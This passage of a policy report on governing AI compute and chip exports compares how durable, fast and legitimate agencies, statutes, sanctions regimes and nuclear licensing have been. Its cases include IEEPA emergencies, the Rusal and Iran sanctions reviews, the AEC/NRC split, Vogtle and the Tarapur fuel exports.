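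Moe's argument is a reason to look closely at who is proposing a compute commission. Chip sellers and people worried about China could both support an independent body, each expecting to control its first appointments. Insulating the commission would then preserve the view of whichever side prevailed when Congress passed the bill, even if the other side's view was better informed.

### Why slow institutions keep their rules longer

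George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) gives a general account of why some policies are hard to change. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the law. Suppose chip policy is measured on a scale from 0 (no sales to China) to 10 (no restrictions), and the House prefers 3 while the president prefers 7. Any existing policy between 3 and 7 is stuck, because moving it either way makes one of them worse off. Adding a Senate that prefers 5 leaves the stuck range unchanged, while adding one that prefers 9 extends it to between 3 and 9. The size of the range depends on how far apart the veto players are, so adding more of them may not change it.

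The deadlock that protects a law from repeal also stops Congress from passing a new one, so better management won't remove the conflict between making rules quickly and making them last.

Changing ECRA takes all three veto players, while changing a chip rule takes only the executive, so the power to make chip rules should last much longer than any particular rule. Callander and Krehbiel put supermajority requirements and delegation into one model of policymaking over time. A legislature that needs a large majority will often fail to update an outdated law, such as one with an old FLOP threshold. Delegation lets someone else update the threshold while the legislature is stuck, but that person can also change it for other reasons.

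### How long agencies last

Many people believe that government agencies never die. David Lewis checked this with the US government's official manual, which lists the agencies it has closed. In Lewis (2002), *The Politics of Agency Termination*, 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period, or 59%. (The paper gives 62%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

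Politics explained a good part of the risk that an agency would end. The yearly risk was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because a threatened agency then had no defender in either branch. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive.

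Lewis's later paper asked whether insulation from the president helps. He used almost the same data and estimated the chance that an agency would last 50 years:

- Agencies whose heads had fixed terms had about a 35% chance, against 25% for others.
- Agencies that could bypass the usual White House budget review had close to a 60% chance, against 20%.
- Agencies with a party-balance rule were more than twice as likely to last as those without one.
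- A statutory basis added 20 to 30 percentage points.

His estimates imply that, after accounting for these features, a commission typically lasts half as long as an agency with a single head. Fixed terms and party balance together multiply an agency's typical life by almost five, so a commission with both would last about two and a half times as long as a similar single-headed agency with neither.

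This seems to favor a compute commission, but the effect of fixed terms is statistically weak, and only 23 agencies had party-balance rules. All the data also predate *Slaughter*, so Lewis's estimates probably overstate what a new commission would gain.

Measures of how long agencies last also depend on what counts as an ending. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if its staff do the same work under a new legal name. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it passed the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. Lewis counts that as a termination because he is studying organisational design, but a railway company might have noticed little change.

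An agency can also lose its capacity without closing. AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, is on Lewis's list of agencies outside the ordinary budget review. In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put almost all AmeriCorps staff on leave and ordered the end of nearly half its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*. Lewis's method would not have recorded this loss of capacity.

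An agency's age protects it from closure less than people assume. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians need time to learn how an agency performs before they decide to close it. Contrary to an older theory, the risk of closure therefore doesn't simply fall from the first year. If a compute agency survived its first two years, that would be weak evidence that it would last.

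### How long orders, programmes and treaties last

Presidents have left about three quarters of executive orders in place, even though these are the easiest decisions to reverse. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. But on his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI.

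Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) models how long executive orders last, partly from features that are fixed when the president signs them. The revocations in its data are hard to interpret. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 old ones, which the White House called obsolete or inactive. That order accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in the data, and the main results weaken without it. Many of the surviving orders are presumably also obsolete or inactive.

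A decision that is easy to reverse doesn't always get reversed. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that a president's action can strengthen the groups that benefit from it and reduce opposition to it, making it harder for a later president to undo. Permission to export chips could work this way. After two years of sales, the seller would have revenue to defend and its customers would have built around its products. A ban gains defenders more slowly because most of the people it protects don't know they benefit.

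Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and closures, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Changes were more common when control of Congress switched parties. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, puts the risk that a programme will mutate or die at 4% to 5% a year in its first decade. That compounds to between 34% and 40% over ten years.

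Treaties seem to last longer. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left unilaterally only 572 times. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts far more withdrawals, over 4,800, because it covers every publicly registered treaty from 1919 to 2019. It also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones. Good Authority's *Good to know* counts 488 exits from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, with no rise over the last 10 to 15 years.

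The *ExitUS Dataset* records more than 160 times since 1945 that the United States has withdrawn support from an international agreement or organisation, or roughly two a year. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation usually survives the loss of one member, though several departures together can end it. I would not expect a compute treaty to survive the loss of the United States, or of the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because it would have little left to control.

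Counting exits also misses treaties that end on schedule. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that withdrawal clauses are pervasive, although scholars had largely ignored them. Barbara Koremenos coded a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, and argues that governments deliberately choose expiry dates and escape clauses to suit how uncertain they are about the future. The 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, for example, was written to last five years. Its expiry would not appear in a count of withdrawals, and it would be odd to call that a failure.

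None of these studies covers compute, and each is a poor match for it in a different way.

| What researchers followed | What counts as the end | Why it fits compute badly |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies created 1946–97 | The organisation closes or loses its identity | Chip rules can change completely while BIS stays open |
| Executive orders | A later president revokes the order | BIS makes most chip policy through regulations and licences |
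| Federal programmes begun 1971–2003 | The programme closes, shrinks or changes | Most programmes hand out money, while chip controls cost companies money |
| Treaties and international organisations | A member leaves | No compute treaty exists, and a few countries control the supply |

The studies also measure durability in different ways. A 50-year survival rate for agencies can't be compared with an exit rate per ratification, so the figures can't be used to rank the four institutions. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Lewis's finding that agencies with a statutory basis last longer than those the executive creates.

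### Durable rules may simply be the uncontroversial ones

Even that comparison may mislead, because Congress and the executive deal with different kinds of problems. Suppose that 90% of uncontroversial measures and 40% of contested ones last ten years, whoever makes them. If four fifths of statutes but only three tenths of executive measures are uncontroversial, 80% of statutes and 55% of executive measures will last. That is a gap of 25 points, even though enacting a measure as a statute did not make it last longer.

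Lewis tried to correct for this by accounting for what each agency did, its size, whether it was meant to be temporary and whether government was divided when it began. But he acknowledged that he lacked the ideal measure, which would be how much support an agency had among the people it served. The bias could also run the other way for insulated agencies. Congress insulates an agency mainly when it distrusts the president on that subject, so these agencies may start with more enemies than most, which would make their long lives more impressive than they look.

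In the decades after the Second World War, countries with independent central banks tended to have lower inflation, which seems to support Rogoff's argument for delegation. But Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a financial industry opposed to inflation explained both the independence and the low inflation. If he was right, a country without that support couldn't lower inflation just by passing a law to make its central bank independent.

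Studying only survivors makes agencies look more durable than they are. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman found that 27 of 421 agencies had ended, while Lewis found that 251 of 426 had. Kaufman started from agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those dates. Sanctions, nuclear licensing and radio spectrum, the three historical cases most often compared with compute, have a similar weakness, since people remember them because the institutions lasted.

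A compute statute would probably be among the contested measures. Large companies oppose tight chip controls, many legislators want them, and the president's position has changed. Scheffler (2024) studies a contested law, the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to expand health insurance. The Act survived, but Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the choices that help a law pass can make it easier to undo. A chip bill that passes by adding waivers and an expiry date would face the same tradeoff. It might remain law for decades while a president used the waivers to approve most sales.

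## The record of economic sanctions

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that governments use to pressure a foreign state, company or person. They are a useful comparison for compute because the president, Congress and the UN Security Council have all imposed and lifted them, sometimes on the same country within a few years. The one gap in the comparison is that no independent agency runs American sanctions.

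### Emergencies that rarely end

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control dealings with enemy powers during the First World War. In the 1930s Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies and to transactions inside the United States. Presidents then used it to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and, on one occasion, tax imports. They seldom had to declare a new emergency because the old ones stayed open. Congressional committees in the 1970s found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report updated in September 2025.

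Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977. The president now has to declare a separate emergency for each use, report on it to Congress and renew it every year. A House report of the time described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief". Congress also gave itself a legislative veto over emergencies, but after *Chadha* it had to replace the veto with a joint resolution.

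Presidents had declared four emergencies under the 1917 Act in the four decades before IEEPA. By September 2025 they had declared 77 under IEEPA, and 46 of those were still in force. In an average four-year term, presidents declare six IEEPA emergencies and end two. The first IEEPA emergency dates from 1979, when Iranians took American embassy staff hostage. Every later president has renewed it, largely to provide a legal basis for settling who owns the former Shah's assets.

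Emergencies declared in the 1980s lasted four years on average, those from the 1990s 12 years, and those from the 2000s 16 years. The later figures will keep rising because they include emergencies still in effect. Between 2019 and September 2025, members of Congress introduced 23 joint resolutions to end emergencies, 11 of them involving IEEPA. No emergency has ended without the president's agreement.

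The annual renewal of national emergencies gets little attention. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that a 1995 emergency behind many of the Iran sanctions technically lapsed for two months in 2018. The White House had renewed it in mid-January 2017 and didn't renew it again until March 2018. Presidents still renew the 2001 emergency on export controls, although ECRA has made it largely unnecessary.

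Presidents have also widened their targets. They first used IEEPA against foreign governments, and later against terrorist groups, drug traffickers and hackers. A 2001 order on the Balkans dropped the word "foreign" from its description of the people it covered, so it could apply to American citizens. In 2023 Joe Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, and in 2025 Donald Trump used it for the tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down. Congress meant to narrow this power, but it has grown for almost fifty years, and the powers in a compute statute with loosely defined triggers could grow in the same way.

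### From a declaration to a blocked account

In 1995, for example, Bill Clinton declared an emergency over Colombian drug trafficking and blocked the property of the people named in an annex to his order. He also authorised the Treasury Secretary to add names without another presidential order, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The Treasury could add anyone who played a significant role in the trade, gave the traffickers material help, or acted for someone already listed.

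The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names. An American bank that holds a listed person's money must block the account. The money still belongs to the owner, but nobody may move it without a licence from OFAC. The 1995 order applied even to contracts signed before it. Since 2001 the government has also been able to block property while it is still investigating. An owner can petition OFAC or sue, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the owner never sees.

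Blocking an asset does not confiscate it. The 2001 amendments let the president take ownership of foreign assets in an armed conflict, but the Congressional Research Service found only one apparent use of that power, against Iraqi state property in 2003. In every other case, officials can undo a freeze by issuing a licence or removing a name from the sanctions list.

The executive branch can impose sanctions very quickly. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Treasury blocked the assets of VTB, the country's second-largest bank, the same day. Four days later it prohibited Americans from dealing with Russia's central bank. Biden banned imports of Russian oil on March 8. Congress passed its own ban in April, with no senator voting against it, and Biden signed it a month after issuing his order.

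But the executive had a head start, because Biden had declared the emergency behind most of these measures in April 2021, ten months before the invasion, in response to other Russian conduct. Over the winter, while Russian troops gathered at the border, officials also prepared sanctions with allies and held them back as a threat. The speed of the response therefore shows how quickly the executive could carry out a plan under a power it already had. Compute policy has seldom had such a clear trigger, and officials spent most of the four years it took to deal with remote rental of chips deciding what to do.

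### A majority that lost

Congress has tried harder to control the lifting of sanctions than their imposition. In the summer of 2017, many members feared that Trump would ease the sanctions on Russia as a favour to Moscow. Congress passed a new sanctions law by 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House, margins large enough to override a veto.

Section 216 of that law requires the president to send Congress a report and wait 30 days before ending a sanction, waiving it for a particular person or issuing a licence that significantly changes policy towards Russia. The wait is 60 days if the report arrives between July 10 and September 7. If both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval, he must wait up to 12 more days, and another 10 if he vetoes it. If Congress does nothing, he can go ahead. The section's text appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's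 Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed a late amendment that exempted OFAC's routine licences.

In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Rusal, Russia's largest aluminium producer, because its main owner was Oleg Deripaska, an ally of Vladimir Putin. Aluminium prices quickly rose 20%, and at one point 35%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Russia Sanctions Test in the U.S. Senate* (2019). Within two weeks Treasury suspended the sanctions and began looking for a way to end them. In December it notified Congress that it would lift them, because Deripaska had agreed to cut his holdings from 70% to 45%.

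The 30 days ran through Christmas and the start of a new Congress. On January 4 a supporter of the resolution told the Senate that if they had waited another day, it would have been too late (Congressional Record, 2019). On January 16 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to move the resolution forward, three votes short of the 60 it needed, with 11 Republicans joining the Democrats (Associated Press, 2019). The House voted 362 to 53 against the administration the next day. The Texas Tribune's *Just 5 of the 38 Texans in Congress voted to support Trump* (2019) shows that few Republicans defended the deal even in a Republican state. Treasury lifted the sanctions ten days after the House vote.

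Three more votes would probably have changed little, since the Senate was also ten votes short of overriding a veto. The prospect of a vote may still have led Treasury to demand more of Deripaska, an effect that would not show up in the vote count.

The law also limited members to accepting or rejecting the deal as a whole, because section 216 fixes the wording of the resolution. They couldn't choose the better options that the Council on Foreign Relations suggested, such as keeping the sanctions suspended with clear instructions about when to restore them. A review of chip sales on this model, like the one in the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act, could stop a sale but couldn't reduce the quantity or attach conditions.

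### Relief that lasted and relief that didn't

Congress had used a similar procedure two years earlier. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and the UK to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. A law passed that May gave Congress 60 days to approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*. A resolution of disapproval got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to advance. The House voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the deal, but the deal still took effect.

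Barack Obama had made the nuclear agreement with Iran as a political commitment, without a treaty vote or a statute. The American sanctions laws against Iran remained in place while he waived them. When Trump withdrew in May 2018, he only had to stop issuing the waivers and sign an order restoring the sanctions that Obama had revoked. The first sanctions returned 90 days later. Congress could have restored them the previous autumn, when Trump's refusal to certify the deal opened a 60-day window for a fast-track vote, but it did not.

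The sanctions on Syria outlasted the government they targeted. The Caesar Act, which Congress passed in 2019, more than three years after the House first approved a version of it, threatened sanctions against foreigners who did significant business with Bashar al-Assad's government. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the State Department could waive the Act by certifying that a waiver served American security interests. The department did so in May 2025, but a waiver lasted only 180 days, too short to reassure investors in long-term projects such as power stations.

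Congress repealed the Caesar Act a year after Assad fell and about seven months after the waiver. The repeal was part of the annual defence bill, which the Senate passed by 77 to 20 (Ruthven, 2025, *Trump signs bill that includes repeal of Caesar Act sanctions on Syria*). The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, argues that the repeal removed much of the uncertainty that had deterred almost all economic engagement with Syria. A later president could still sanction Syrians under IEEPA, but would need Congress to reinstate the Caesar Act.

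The repeal has a weak safeguard. For four years the president must report regularly on whether Syria meets eight conditions, including protecting minorities and acting against terrorist groups. Congress wrote that he "may consider" targeted sanctions if he can't certify this for two reporting periods in a row, but he could have considered them without this provision.

Both cases suggest that sanctions relief lasts longer when Congress votes for it. They aren't a fair test, though, because the Iran deal divided Congress bitterly, while Assad's fall removed the main reason for the Caesar Act.

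### Snapback and the power of the default

The Iran deal required the UN Security Council to lift its own sanctions, which created a problem for the negotiators. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore them, since it would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China.

Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2015, allowed sanctions on Iran to return through a rule known as snapback. Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according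 to The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule on August 28, 2025, before it was due to expire that October. On September 19 four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China tried to delay the process by six months and failed. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27.

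The same votes can produce opposite results when the default changes. In the two American cases below, the "opposite default" is a rule that the president may act only if both chambers approve.

| Decision | Vote | Result under the actual default | Likely result under the opposite default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, 2015 | 58–42 in the Senate to advance disapproval | The deal went ahead | Congress blocks the deal |
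| Rusal, 2019 | 57–42 in the Senate to advance disapproval | Treasury lifted the sanctions | The sanctions stay |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | 4–9 in the Council on continuing relief | The sanctions returned | Russia or China vetoes their return |

Members of Congress might vote differently if the default changed. A senator who expects a veto can oppose the president with little risk, and some of the 57 senators who opposed the Rusal deal might have backed it if their votes had decided whether aluminium prices jumped again. Still, the deal had only 42 supporters in the Senate and 53 in the House, so the administration would have had to win over many more members.

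In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use snapback. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution still named it as a participant, whatever had happened to the "non-binding" deal. Thirteen of the other 14 members disputed its right to use snapback, and other governments carried on as before. Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati (2020), in *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*, trace the dispute to the phrase "participant state". An automatic rule still depends on governments agreeing about who may trigger it, because they have to enforce the result. Russia and China rejected the 2025 snapback too, so the sanctions returned more fully in law than in practice.

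### How far the comparison with compute goes

BIS works much as OFAC does. It keeps a list of restricted companies, licenses exceptions and pursues evaders who set up a new firm or ship through a third country. Both offices have trouble with companies that listed parties partly own. OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed people own at least half of it, so Deripaska's companies fell outside the rule because he held only 45%. The Council on Foreign Relations complained that some of his shares were going to relatives and to his own foundation. BIS adopted a similar 50% test in September 2025, then suspended it in November during a trade truce with China.

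The Rusal case also shows that a government comes under pressure to relent when it sanctions a company that many others depend on. Treasury gave way to aluminium buyers in two weeks, and European governments lobbied Congress on Rusal's behalf. Officials who cut off a major chip buyer or cloud company should expect similar pressure from its suppliers and customers.

The comparison between economic sanctions and chip export controls fails most clearly on reversibility. A government can freeze money again after it has been released, but restoring a ban on chip exports stops only future shipments. If a president allowed a Chinese company to buy 100,000 H200s, the company could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP training run about every 12 days, even after the ban was restored. A snapback rule for chip exports would therefore come too late, and any review has to happen before delivery. This favours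 a default under which sales to a restricted country wait for approval.

Rented compute is much more like a bank account. The cloud company keeps the chips and can end a customer's access the same day, so governments could safely allow rentals under a snapback rule that cuts off customers who break the conditions. Sanctions are probably a better model for remote rental than for the other four compute decisions.

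OFAC's lists also need less technical upkeep than chip rules, because a name stays valid until the person dies or the company reorganises, while performance limits go out of date. The United States can do more alone in finance than in chips because most large banks need access to dollars.

### Scoring the institutions

Treasury has the expertise to trace ownership, but it badly misjudged the aluminium market in 2018. Congress depended on Treasury's documents when it reviewed the Rusal deal. The Security Council relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and France told the Council that Iran's restrictions had left the inspectors with large gaps in their knowledge. The snapback of UN sanctions may have widened those gaps, since Iran responded by moving to suspend a new inspection agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal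 After UN Sanctions Return*.

The review procedure is hardest to score on legitimacy. It requires the president to give reasons and members to vote in public, which ordinary IEEPA decisions do not. Yet it twice let a president proceed despite majority opposition in both chambers. One reform that Casey and colleagues discuss would require Congress to approve emergencies by joint resolution, much as only Congress can extend the import surcharge beyond 150 days.

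| Who decided | Speed | Expertise | Democratic legitimacy | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and Treasury, under IEEPA | High: days, if an emergency is already in force | High on ownership, lower on markets | Low: no vote, and some secret evidence | Emergencies last for decades, but single measures can end in weeks |
| Congress, by statute | Low: from six weeks to over three years | Medium: depends on the executive for facts | High | High, unless the president can waive the law |
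| Congress, by reviewing relief | Medium: 30 to 60 days | Low: little time and borrowed documents | Medium: public votes, but majorities lose | Low: failed to stop relief in 2015 and 2019 |
| UN Security Council | Low to reach agreement, 30 days to restore sanctions | Medium: borrowed from IAEA inspectors | Low: governments vote, and five have vetoes | Medium: snapback lasted its planned ten years |

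## The record of nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed nuclear power in the United States since 1975. Unlike the agencies that run American sanctions, it is independent. It decides who may build a reactor in the country and who may buy American nuclear fuel. Congress created it after an earlier agency had spent two decades both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

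### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology and created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies, largely because it feared that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would develop nuclear power first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker 2000), written when Walker was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, argues that the new law gave the AEC duties that a single agency couldn't reconcile. The AEC had to build weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's accidents.

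In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reported that it didn't have enough information to say the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners issued a construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although little radiation escaped.

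Tests of emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 were a worse embarrassment for the AEC. Researchers let the water escape through a break in a small model reactor and then pumped in emergency cooling water. About 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, with a core nine inches long instead of 144, so the result proved little by itself. But the AEC was asking the White House to back its breeder programme at the time, and it tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

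The Commerce Department has a milder version of this conflict, since it promotes American exports and also restricts them through BIS.

### The committee that nearly ran the commission

Congress had tried to keep control of the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that every bill on atomic energy had to go to this committee, which could send the same text to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, members of the same committee settled the differences. The committee had about 20 staff when most committees could have four professionals and six clerks.

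The Joint Committee's greatest advantage was information. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. From 1951 the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days before acting on them.

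The delegation model described earlier predicts that legislators who know more can delegate less, and the Joint Committee fits that prediction. It often worked out policy with the AEC while a matter was still open, and it pushed through projects that presidents opposed. But nearly all its members wanted more nuclear power, and other legislators had neither the information nor the interest to challenge them. The committee and the AEC settled much of the policy in private negotiation. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it in August 1977.

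Congress could still give a joint committee on compute its own engineers and a legal right to BIS's files, but it couldn't restore the 30-day veto, which *Chadha* ended. The old committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and the Senate. The old committee's monopoly would be harder to recreate because several existing committees already want authority over chips.

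### What Congress changed in 1974

Critics of the AEC said that letting it regulate nuclear power was like asking a fox to guard the henhouse. Richard Nixon wanted a new agency for a different reason. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he hoped it would license power stations faster. Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC on October 11, 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration both began work on January 19, 1975, and the latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

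The NRC gained final authority over reactor safety, which the AEC's regulatory staff had never had. It gave up the laboratories and the weapons programme, along with the budget and political influence that came with them. Two and a half years later it also lost the Joint Committee, which had been a demanding overseer but had reliably defended it in Congress.

Splitting the agency removed a conflict of interest, but it didn't give the regulator better information. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, as Walker recounts, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then set up an office to analyse operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. A regulator of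 frontier compute would need the same flow of incident reports, regardless of who appointed its head.

### One licence from start to finish

The two reactors that Southern Nuclear added to its Vogtle power station in Georgia were the first to receive a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Under the AEC's system, a company got a construction permit first and applied for permission to operate after building the plant. A combined licence settles most safety questions before construction begins.

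The dates below come from the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*, except the date of the permission for early work, which comes from the agency's press release on the decision.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Southern applies | March 28, 2008 |
| NRC accepts the application for review | May 30, 2008 |
| Staff send the first round of technical questions | By January 14, 2009 |
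| Staff send follow-up questions | By July 22, 2009 |
| NRC allows some early foundation work | August 26, 2009 |
| Draft environmental statement opens for comment | September 10, 2010 |
| Staff finish a safety evaluation with no open items | December 1, 2010 |
| ACRS finishes its review | March 3, 2011 |
| Staff publish the final safety evaluation | August 5, 2011 |
| Commissioners hold the mandatory hearing | September 27–28, 2011 |
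| Commissioners approve the licences, 4–1 | February 9, 2012 |

Licensing Vogtle took nearly four years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes most of the delay to the reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, which the NRC was reviewing separately. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, but Westinghouse then had to amend it, partly to meet a new rule on aircraft strikes. The NRC certified the amended version on December 30, 2011, and the commissioners voted on Vogtle 41 days later. Another AP1000 project, in South Carolina, waited for the same certification and got its licence a month after Vogtle. Approving a design once saves work on later applications, but a delay in that approval can hold up every applicant using the design.

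Reviewing the licence took a lot of skilled labour. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023) puts the average for combined licences at eight sites at about 89,000 staff hours, or roughly 50 people working for a year, with a range of 44,000 to 178,000 hours. At the 2022 rate of $290 an hour, the average comes to about $26 million, plus $5 million for contractors. Vogtle's licence probably cost more than average because the plant was the first to use its design. Even so, the fees were a very small fraction of the $14 billion that the two reactors were expected to cost (Scheele, *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*, 2012).

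Applicants pay these fees, so the NRC's income rises with its workload. ECRA, as Congress passed it, bars BIS from charging for licence applications, so a surge in chip exports increases the bureau's workload without adding staff.

The industry doubts that the hours the NRC spends on reviews make reactors safer. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) compared the inflation-adjusted costs of design reviews since the late 1980s. One that ended in 1997 cost $24 million, and one still unfinished in 2015 had already cost $95 million. The Institute, which lobbies for the industry, says NRC staff asked for details they didn't need and reopened questions they had already settled. Designs differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase was waste, but it suggests that more experienced reviewers won't necessarily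 work faster.

The NRC's work continued after it issued the licences. Southern had to pass 875 agreed tests and inspections on the first new reactor, which it later cut to 398 by amending the licence. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* records 195 requests for amendments and about 53,500 hours of direct inspection across both units. Roberts's *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation from Southern's side, gives 143,000 hours by mid-2022, which includes indirect work. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, so construction took about three times as long as the licence review.

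The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the dissenting vote because he wanted the licence to require the safety changes that the agency was planning after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. BIS issues export licences without a public vote or published dissents, so outsiders seldom learn when officials disagreed.

### Tarapur, where three institutions decided one export

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to Tarapur, an American-built power station near Bombay, for 30 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which, after a grace period of up to two years, barred exports of nuclear fuel to countries that didn't open all their civilian nuclear facilities to inspectors from the IAEA. India refused to accept the inspections.

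The Act gave the executive branch, the NRC and Congress each a role in export licensing. The executive branch sent its opinion to the NRC, which could grant or refuse a licence. If the NRC refused, the president could authorise the export himself, and Congress then had 60 days in session to block it by a resolution of both chambers, which didn't need his signature. Jimmy Carter first used this override in April 1978, for a smaller shipment, and told Congress that its veto over his decision might be unconstitutional (Carter 1978). The House voted 227 to 181 against blocking that shipment, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978).

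India applied for two more loads of fuel, in September 1978 and August 1979. The State Department recommended the first in March 1979, but the NRC sent back more questions, and by the spring of 1980 the two-year grace period had run out. The State Department still argued that it covered both applications because India had filed them in time. A legal analysis at the NRC cited Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, who had told Congress in 1978 that buyers would have to accept full inspections within two years.

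In May 1980 the commissioners refused the licences by four votes to none. The NRC (1980) noted in its order that the fifth commissioner, who had missed the meeting, would have voted the same way.

On June 19 Carter overrode them. *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) authorised the export of nearly 40 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and spare parts for the station. Carter argued that the United States had to prove it was a reliable supplier. His administration also didn't want a quarrel with India six months after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan.

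The House voted 298 to 98 on September 18 to block the fuel shipment, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. (The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* lists 97 votes against.) Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, and on September 24 the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 to 46. The fuel would have stayed in the United States if two of those 48 senators had changed sides.

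The decision came two years after India's first application and held only until 1982, when, after more arguments over deliveries, the United States agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Buyers of American chips can also turn to other suppliers, though the alternatives are currently worse.

The process did better on legitimacy than on speed. The commissioners applied the statute as written, the president signed a statement of his diplomatic reasons, and members of Congress voted publicly, so no one could present a political choice as a technical finding. Chip exports to China have no comparable procedure. BIS can reject other departments' advice or follow White House instructions without telling the public which it has done.

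The same 46 votes would fall far short today, because since *Chadha* the opponents would also have to override a veto.

### Deadlines and dismissals

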